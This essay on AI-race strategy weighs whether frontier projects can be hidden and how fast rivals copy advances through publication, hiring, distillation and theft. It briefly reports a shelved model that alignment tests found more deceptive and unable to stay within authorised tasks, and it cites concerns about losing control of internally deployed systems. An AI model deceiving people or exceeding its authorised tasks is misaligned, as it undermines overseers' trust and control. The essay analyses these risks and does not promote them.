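An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, a hidden site with 100,000 H100s would need about four months to match the largest training run of mid-2025. If the largest runs have kept growing fourfold a year, the site would need about two and a half years to match the largest run from the end of 2026. It would need about 160 years to match the run that Berg and Ho thought a national project could manage by the end of 2027.

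A site of this size could therefore reproduce last year's models, which might already be dangerous, but it would fall further behind every year unless it had much better methods or stole other people's. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from the AI Futures Project, that a secret Chinese project with 1.5 per cent of the country's compute would need more than ten years to gain a decisive strategic advantage. That estimate depends on an agreement that also slows the spread of better algorithms, which a hidden project could otherwise learn from others.

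The site would also need 150 to 200 megawatts. A country could generate that covertly. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. The country could also install the chips in a steelworks that already uses that much power, where the electricity bill and the heat would not look unusual.

Some people have suggested hiding a data center on the seabed, where cold water would cool the chips. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, found that power and cooling would be manageable but repairs would not. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, faults would interrupt a run on 100,000 H100s about every half hour, and technicians often fix such faults by hand.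 A state could install many spares, but this would be slow and expensive. Satellites would probably miss the warm water above the site, but they could see the construction, which would need unusual steel hulls and one of perhaps 20 to 30 ships able to lay the power cable. Teague and colleagues consider an underground site or a disguised factory more likely.

### Many sites, or somebody else's cloud

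A developer could use a hundred small buildings instead of trying to hide one large one. Each would hold 1,000 H100-equivalents and look from outside like part of a hospital. Training across distant sites is slower because they have to exchange updates, but researchers keep finding methods that need less communication.

Splitting the project across many sites makes each one harder to find, but it also gives outsiders more chances to find one. If they had a 2 per cent chance of discovering any given site in a year, independently of the others, they would have an 87 per cent chance of discovering at least one of a hundred sites that year. Discovering one site might not expose the rest, but it would show investigators what to look for. Every site also needs staff, who could leak information.

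MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) identifies this kind of training as a gap in an international agreement that MIRI researchers had proposed. The agreement would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A developer with 100,000 H100s would need more than 6,000 clusters to stay within that limit. Such a scheme would rely more on tracking chips from the factory than on searching for buildings. Tracking is possible because so few companies can make the chips, but it would not help with chips that had already disappeared.

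Small sites will also become more capable. The amount of work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. A 10-megawatt building that does the work of 10,000 H100s today could therefore do the work of about 41,000 three years from now. Better algorithms would let it achieve more with the same computing power.

A project can also hide by renting computing power, which leaves the data centre in plain view and keeps only the customer and the purpose secret. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that American cloud companies own about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, and that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million of them. Its main point is that nobody outside the cloud companies knows the figure, and the cloud companies may not know it either. Even the lower number is about 3 per cent of the world's total,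 more than twice the AI Futures Project's highest estimate of the share China could divert.

A customer could also divide its work among several cloud companies, using a different name with each, so that no order looked large enough to report. Banks have the same problem with customers who split up large deposits. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* ("AML" stands for anti-money-laundering) proposes a system that would monitor key points in the supply of AI infrastructure to detect preparations for a large training run as well as the run itself.

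Cloud computing is a better way for a company to hide a large AI project than for a government, because a government that feared sabotage would hardly want to keep its most important secret on its rival's computers.

### Known companies with unknown models

An AI company could surprise people with a model trained in a publicly known data centre, because satellite images don't show whether the chips are being used to serve customers or to train a better model. Even when Epoch AI has measured a data centre well, it sometimes can't tell which company is using it.

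The delay between finishing a model and announcing it varies widely. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. For the last five weeks of that period, people talked to it through Microsoft's Bing search engine without knowing which model it was.

Claude Mythos Preview stayed secret for less time. Staff began using an early version widely on 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's system card (2026). Fortune revealed the model's name and existence 30 days later, on 26 March, because Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly readable data store. Anthropic announced the model and described its abilities on 7 April, after 42 days, but gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

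A six-week delay does not matter much at the current pace of AI progress. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about a quarter in six weeks. But at the 50-fold pace that *AI 2027* imagines, the same delay would hide almost six years of ordinary progress.

AI companies do not release every model they develop. On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Without a release, outsiders could not measure the model's abilities for themselves, so withholding a model, even for good reasons, makes a company's progress harder to see.

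Hiding an ability is easier than using it unnoticed. One commenter on Grace's post imagined a hedge fund that secretly builds an AI to trade, break codes and understand business documents. Other traders would notice as soon as the fund had a decisive advantage, and an insider trading investigation would soon reveal the reason. Using a model for AI research is easier to hide, because a company can do it without dealing with anyone outside.

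In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, argue that once AI can automate much of AI research, a company may keep its best systems for its own use and improve them very quickly while its public products change little. They worry that people could lose control of such a system before anyone outside the company knew it existed, or that a small group could use it to gain power without the usual checks. They recommend that companies apply their safety policies to internal use as well as to releases, specify which staff may use a system and for what purposes, and share some information with governments.

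METR's finding at Anthropic is the best evidence so far that a large AI project could stay hidden, since part of the acceleration appeared only in models the company had not released. It is also evidence against the most extreme version of that scenario, because Anthropic gave METR access and a rough estimate of the acceleration became public within weeks, although the company removed many of the details.

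### What companies have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. The 100,000-chip site described above would pass that threshold in about three days. But the Act regulates models that companies put on the market, and it exempts research and development before that point. Its preamble also suggests an exemption for models used only for internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether a model that writes much of a company's code would qualify. The Act does not cover systems built only for military or national security purposes, so it would not apply to a secret government project of that kind.

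No U.S. federal law requires a developer to reveal a model it uses only internally. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Compliance with Trump's 2026 order on early government access is voluntary, and the order does not cover models that a company never plans to release.

California comes closest to regulating internal use. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those internal risks, normally every three months. Officials may therefore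 learn about a dangerous internal model before the public does, but they rely on the company's own assessments, and the law does not require the company to announce each new model it uses internally.

Financial rules can produce disclosures too. In a document for investors, Anthropic revealed that it had met its own threshold for accelerated research. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* asks for more, including regular disclosure of how far companies have automated their research. It presents this as a return to older habits, since OpenAI published GPT-3's design and training recipe in 2020. A company that believes its methods are its main advantage will be reluctant to publish them.

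### Whether rivals would sabotage a project they could see

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a state could not safely bid for dominance in AI. Its rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and disable it before it succeeded. They might begin with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and finally bomb the data centres. Because every major power could do this to the others, none would try to race ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

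A large project would probably be vulnerable. Epoch AI finds the biggest sites using commercial satellite images, and an intelligence agency has better ones. The Harrises' investigation, summarised in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, found that many critical parts of American data centres come mostly or only from China. The Harrises warned that existing weaknesses could doom a superintelligence project from the start.

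Peter Wildeford argues in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that it would be hard to know when to attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a bid for dominance might look much like an ordinary company training its next product. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only roughly estimate the company's acceleration. A foreign government would usually have worse information, and it would have to decide whether to risk a war on that basis. If it waited for certainty, it might act too late. Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that a threat can deter even if nobody is sure when the other side would carry it out. That uncertainty might make a cautious government slow down, but it also makes a mistaken attack more likely.

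Sabotage might also achieve little. The largest data centre by computing power holds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, no more than about 7 per cent of the world's total, and a company can keep copies of its models elsewhere. An attacker would have to hit many sites, perhaps repeatedly, to gain more than a delay. An undetected attack that corrupted training could do more damage, but it would not deter anybody, because the victim would not know it had been punished.

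RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr question the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence depends on a threat to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike a country that has not attacked it and may have nuclear weapons.

The threat of sabotage would also make AI projects harder for outsiders to observe. Teague and colleagues point out that deterrence by sabotage requires states to be able to find a rival's compute, yet a state that expected an attack would have good reason to bury or scatter its data centres. Doing so would delay the state's project and make it less efficient, which might slow the race a little, but rivals would then know even less about its progress.

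## How quickly rivals rediscover, copy or steal AI advances

Kenneth Payne's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an article in the strategy journal *Survival*, described AI research as scattered among companies and universities, with no large, coordinated and covert effort. Researchers were keen to publicise their results, partly to attract money. A foreign government could have followed most of the world's best AI research at the time by reading papers, whereas in 1943 it needed spies to follow the Manhattan Project. This suggests that leads in AI should be short, because rivals can read about an advance or hire people who worked on it, and they may already be pursuing the same idea.

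Payne expected technical difficulties and a shortage of experts to make AI hard to copy, so that military AI would spread unevenly. He also thought a small lead in AI might matter more than a small lead in nuclear weapons. North Korea's crude bombs can deter much stronger countries, but an AI that is only slightly worse than its rival might lose every time.

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, links openness to short leads more directly. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data, and more of them can stay near the front. He warned that if a working AI needed another six months of work to make it safe, a developer with a two-month lead would have to skip most of that work or let a less careful rival overtake it. Openness could also help a small group if AGI depends on one last idea, since the group could read about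 everything else.

Levin and Maas reply that AI research may not stay open. A government that began a sprint to AGI might, for example, change its rules on immigration, intellectual property and exports. But so far, companies have done more than governments to make AI research secret.

### Publication

Rivals can get a complete method from a paper with little effort. Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and a year later OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used it. But papers usually leave out failed experiments and many small decisions about data. Bostrom also notes that even a published idea takes time to copy, so its inventor has a brief monopoly.

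He thought companies published partly because talented young researchers wanted to build a reputation and preferred employers who let them. But as secrets have become more valuable, companies have had more reason not to publish. OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in a 2020 paper, but in its 2023 report on GPT-4 it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. That delay could extend any lead based on those papers by as much as six months.

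Chinese developers have stayed more open than American ones. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), most publish their code and their models' weights (the trained parameters), which helps them work near the frontier with limited compute. But American companies can read Chinese papers too, and they now share less in return.

### Independent discovery

Researchers who know the same things often have the same idea at about the same time, as physicists did with the chain reaction. In the winter of 2013–14, a team in Amsterdam and another at DeepMind published, within four weeks of each other, what is now called the variational autoencoder, a method for generating images and other data. Independent discovery can end a lead even if nothing leaks, though each team has to pay for its own research.

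Finding a method is easier once somebody has shown that one exists. In late 2020 DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but revealed only its general design, not the details of its architecture or training. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months. Their program, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80 per cent on a measure of how well the predicted shapes matched the real ones, against 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2.

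### From o1 to R1

The best-known case of rapid catching up is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that learned to reason at length a few months after OpenAI's o1 did:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Reuters reports on Q*, the OpenAI work that led to o1 |
| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes GRPO, the training algorithm it later uses for R1 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases a preview of o1 |
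| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek releases a preview of its own reasoning model |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3, the successor to o1 |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3, the model on which it built R1 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, with its weights and a paper |

DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek could learn from OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) had improved the model's reasoning, and that results kept improving with more training and more time to think. OpenAI didn't reveal its algorithm or training problems, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

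DeepSeek had to find a working method itself. Its paper on R1 describes two plausible ideas that failed: searching through many possible sequences of steps, as game-playing programs do, and grading each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method, giving V3 problems with checkable answers and rewarding it mainly for getting them right. On a difficult mathematics contest for American high-school students, the success rate of an experimental version rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

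DeepSeek also had a long head start on the other parts. It had published GRPO seven months before o1 appeared. By Epoch AI's estimates, training V3 took more than 80 per cent of the compute that went into R1. A company that knew everything DeepSeek knew about o1 but had no strong model to train would have needed much longer.

Moonshot, another Chinese company, published a similarly simple method on the same day as R1. That suggests the solution was not very hard to find once researchers knew it existed. Epoch AI has heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until February 2025, so copying may take less time than the gap between releases suggests.

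DeepSeek may also have had help from OpenAI's models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had trained on their outputs. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately for R1, but said that the web pages it trained on contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek could not simply have copied o1's full reasoning, because OpenAI kept that hidden.

If the Q* reports date OpenAI's discovery correctly, the company was about 14 months ahead. Rivals had only rumours for the first ten months, until OpenAI released o1, and the lead lasted another four months after that. OpenAI therefore gained more time from hiding the result than from hiding the method once the result was known. After DeepSeek published its method, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the effect in small models within days, using a simple number game.

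Even with R1, DeepSeek was still behind OpenAI, which had announced o3 a month earlier. Epoch AI scores R1 at 139 and o3 at 147 on its Capabilities Index.

### Staff movement

Researchers who change jobs leave behind their old employer's code, data and chips, but they take with them knowledge that papers omit, such as which experiments failed. Most of the leading American developers are based in California, where employers cannot enforce agreements not to work for a competitor.

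Meta tried to catch up by hiring. In mid-2025, after its Llama 4 models had disappointed, it set up a new laboratory and offered enormous pay to researchers from rival companies. Nine months later it released Muse Spark, which scored within about four points of the best public model on the Epoch index. Hiring doesn't fully explain this result, because Meta also had far more compute than most companies. Meta has since trailed by more on another measure. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, although Meta also has a stronger version of Muse Wonder.

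Staff movement doesn't always help the followers. Epoch AI mentions researchers who left OpenAI for Mistral, a French company with much less compute, but others have moved from poorer organisations to richer ones. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. A leader that can pay so much more may gain as many ideas from the people it hires as it loses when staff leave.

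### Open-weight models

Releasing a model's weights lets anyone run and modify the finished model without asking permission. Luong reports that by March 2026, other developers had made more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen series. But the weights don't include the training data, and a developer who has them may still not know how to build a better model.

Users also need enough hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. At one byte per parameter, just holding the model in memory would take at least 35 H100 chips.

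Companies can also stop releasing weights. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but Meta kept Muse Spark closed. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024. Baidu, another Chinese company, switched from closed to open models after R1 came out.

### Distillation

Distillation transfers some of a model's abilities to another model through its answers. The copier asks the stronger model a great many questions and trains a weaker one on the replies. (In its original, stricter meaning, the second model learns from the probabilities that the first assigns to every possible output, which outsiders usually can't see.)

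Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, can take little data. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples of output from its own R1 model, or roughly 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates from the alleged number of exchanges that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens.

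A much smaller model can't learn everything from a larger model's output. R1 solved 80 per cent of the problems in the contest used to test it. A model with 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on R1's output solved 73 per cent, but one with 1.5 billion solved only 29 per cent. Distilled models may also do well on popular benchmarks but worse elsewhere. A model probably needs its own trial-and-error training to reason well in many settings.

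Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer come close to a leading model's broad abilities with several times less compute, and that the savings are larger on narrow tasks. But a company can distil only models it can use, so a leader can slow rivals by keeping its best model private or restricting who may buy access.

### Theft

A thief who obtains a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with selected researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly online. A model the size of Kimi K3 would take up about 2.8 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in a little over six hours. If the owner limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take almost four weeks, which might give the owner time to detect it.

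Thieves can also steal methods. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details about the design of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where it builds its models.

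Soviet spies obtained a description of the atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed about four years to build one. Stolen model weights, by contrast, would be useful immediately to anyone with enough chips to run them. The thief would still need methods and compute to build the next model, and would fall behind again without further thefts. Nobody can measure how much theft has helped rivals so far, because a successful theft may never become public.

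### How far behind the followers are

Analysts usually measure a lead by the number of months between the releases of models with similar ability. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares an open model with the first closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the time between their release dates. The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in June 2026. It matched GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index, which put it 3.4 months behind by this measure.

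Epoch AI found that open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed models between January and May 2026. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is clearly better. If the open model had to score higher, the gap would be six months. Epoch separately found that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model that set a new record in that period was American.

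The leading American developers are closer together. In Epoch AI's data for May 2026, OpenAI's best public model scored 159, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. A Google model had reached Anthropic's score eight weeks before Anthropic's model came out, and rivals had reached Meta's score nine weeks before Meta's model came out. The scores have margins of error of several points, so the order is uncertain.

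The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) uses a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(a − d)), where *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. Because the method accounts for task difficulty, it can compare models that attempted different sets of tasks.

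CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only two months behind. Some of CAISI's tests are private, which makes them harder to train for. On one of these, which involves rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78. On three public sets of mathematics problems, the two models were within a few points of each other.

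*How far behind are open models* found the same difference between public and private tests. Across 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on public ones and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

Estimates for a single model can therefore vary a great deal. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on 70 narrow cyber tasks and found it closest to a Claude model released 4.3 months earlier, as Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports:

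| Model | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks reported by DeepSeek | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's narrow cyber tasks | 4.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's tests | About 6 |

CAISI belongs to the government of one of the competing countries, but it chose its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, while DeepSeek could choose which benchmarks to report. The private tests probably better predict how a model will do on unfamiliar work, so a lag of six to eight months seems more believable for these models than two or three.

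Some analysts report the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap fell to 6 per cent in June, from 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent. A percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the test. V4 Pro scored 3 per cent lower than GPT-5.5 on CAISI's Stanford mathematics problems, but 44 per cent lower on the private programming test.

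Such measures can disagree widely, as they did for Kimi K3. When Moonshot released the model in July 2026, it tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking by Arena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up. But a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found K3 significantly worse than the newest leading models at cyber tasks, including writing software to exploit security flaws.

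All of these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. In CAISI's July results, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, scored 80 per cent on the private programming test. The public Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61 per cent, and GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent. The followers may be further behind the models that companies keep entirely to themselves.

### How much distillation explains

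On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of it to build competing models.

*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. It is common, and OpenAI, for instance, distils its own large models into cheaper "mini" versions. But the American complaint is about companies using other people's models without permission.

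The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

A rough calculation shows why this is hard to settle. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and MiniMax combined. The compute for the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, and better methods have made training about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Together these amount to a tenfold gain each year, so a developer with the leaders' methods and a tenth of their compute should be about a year behind. If the best Chinese models are seven or eight months behind, something is giving their developers the equivalent of two to three times the compute they have.

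Going by Epoch AI's estimate of what distillation saves, it could account for all of that. But better data, shared research or a focus on benchmarks could too, and some Chinese companies have more compute than Zhipu and MiniMax. There is more to explain if Chinese developers are also behind on methods.

Another clue is that K3 did much worse on cyber tasks than on others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. That would make sense if Moonshot had trained K3 on American models' answers to ordinary questions, since American companies try to stop their models from helping with cyberattacks. But Moonshot may also have put less effort into cyber skills.

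The best evidence would come from cutting off access and seeing whether the gap grows. Something like this may be happening. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as American companies crack down on distillation. But export controls are also limiting China's supply of chips, so a wider gap would not show whether the crackdown or the chip shortage had caused it.

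### Copying with less compute

A developer that learns a rival's method still needs time to apply it. Epoch AI points out that even if a developer fully understood a new model on the day of its release, it might need three months to train its own. The leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for research. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, has said that the gap with the United States may be widening.

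China has more companies that could catch up than the United States does. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones. With so many teams, one is likely to reproduce any particular advance fairly soon. But they have to divide a limited supply of chips, and a single team might do more with all the chips.

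Compute could matter even more if AI systems help develop better AI, because a company with ten times as many chips can run far more of these systems as researchers. Kokotajlo thought a lead of four months to three years might be decisive if it lasted through a takeoff. The leading American developers seem to be only about two months apart, but their lead over China is within his range. Openness and copying are therefore a stronger reason to doubt that one American company will pull far ahead of the others than to doubt that several of them together could pull far ahead of China.
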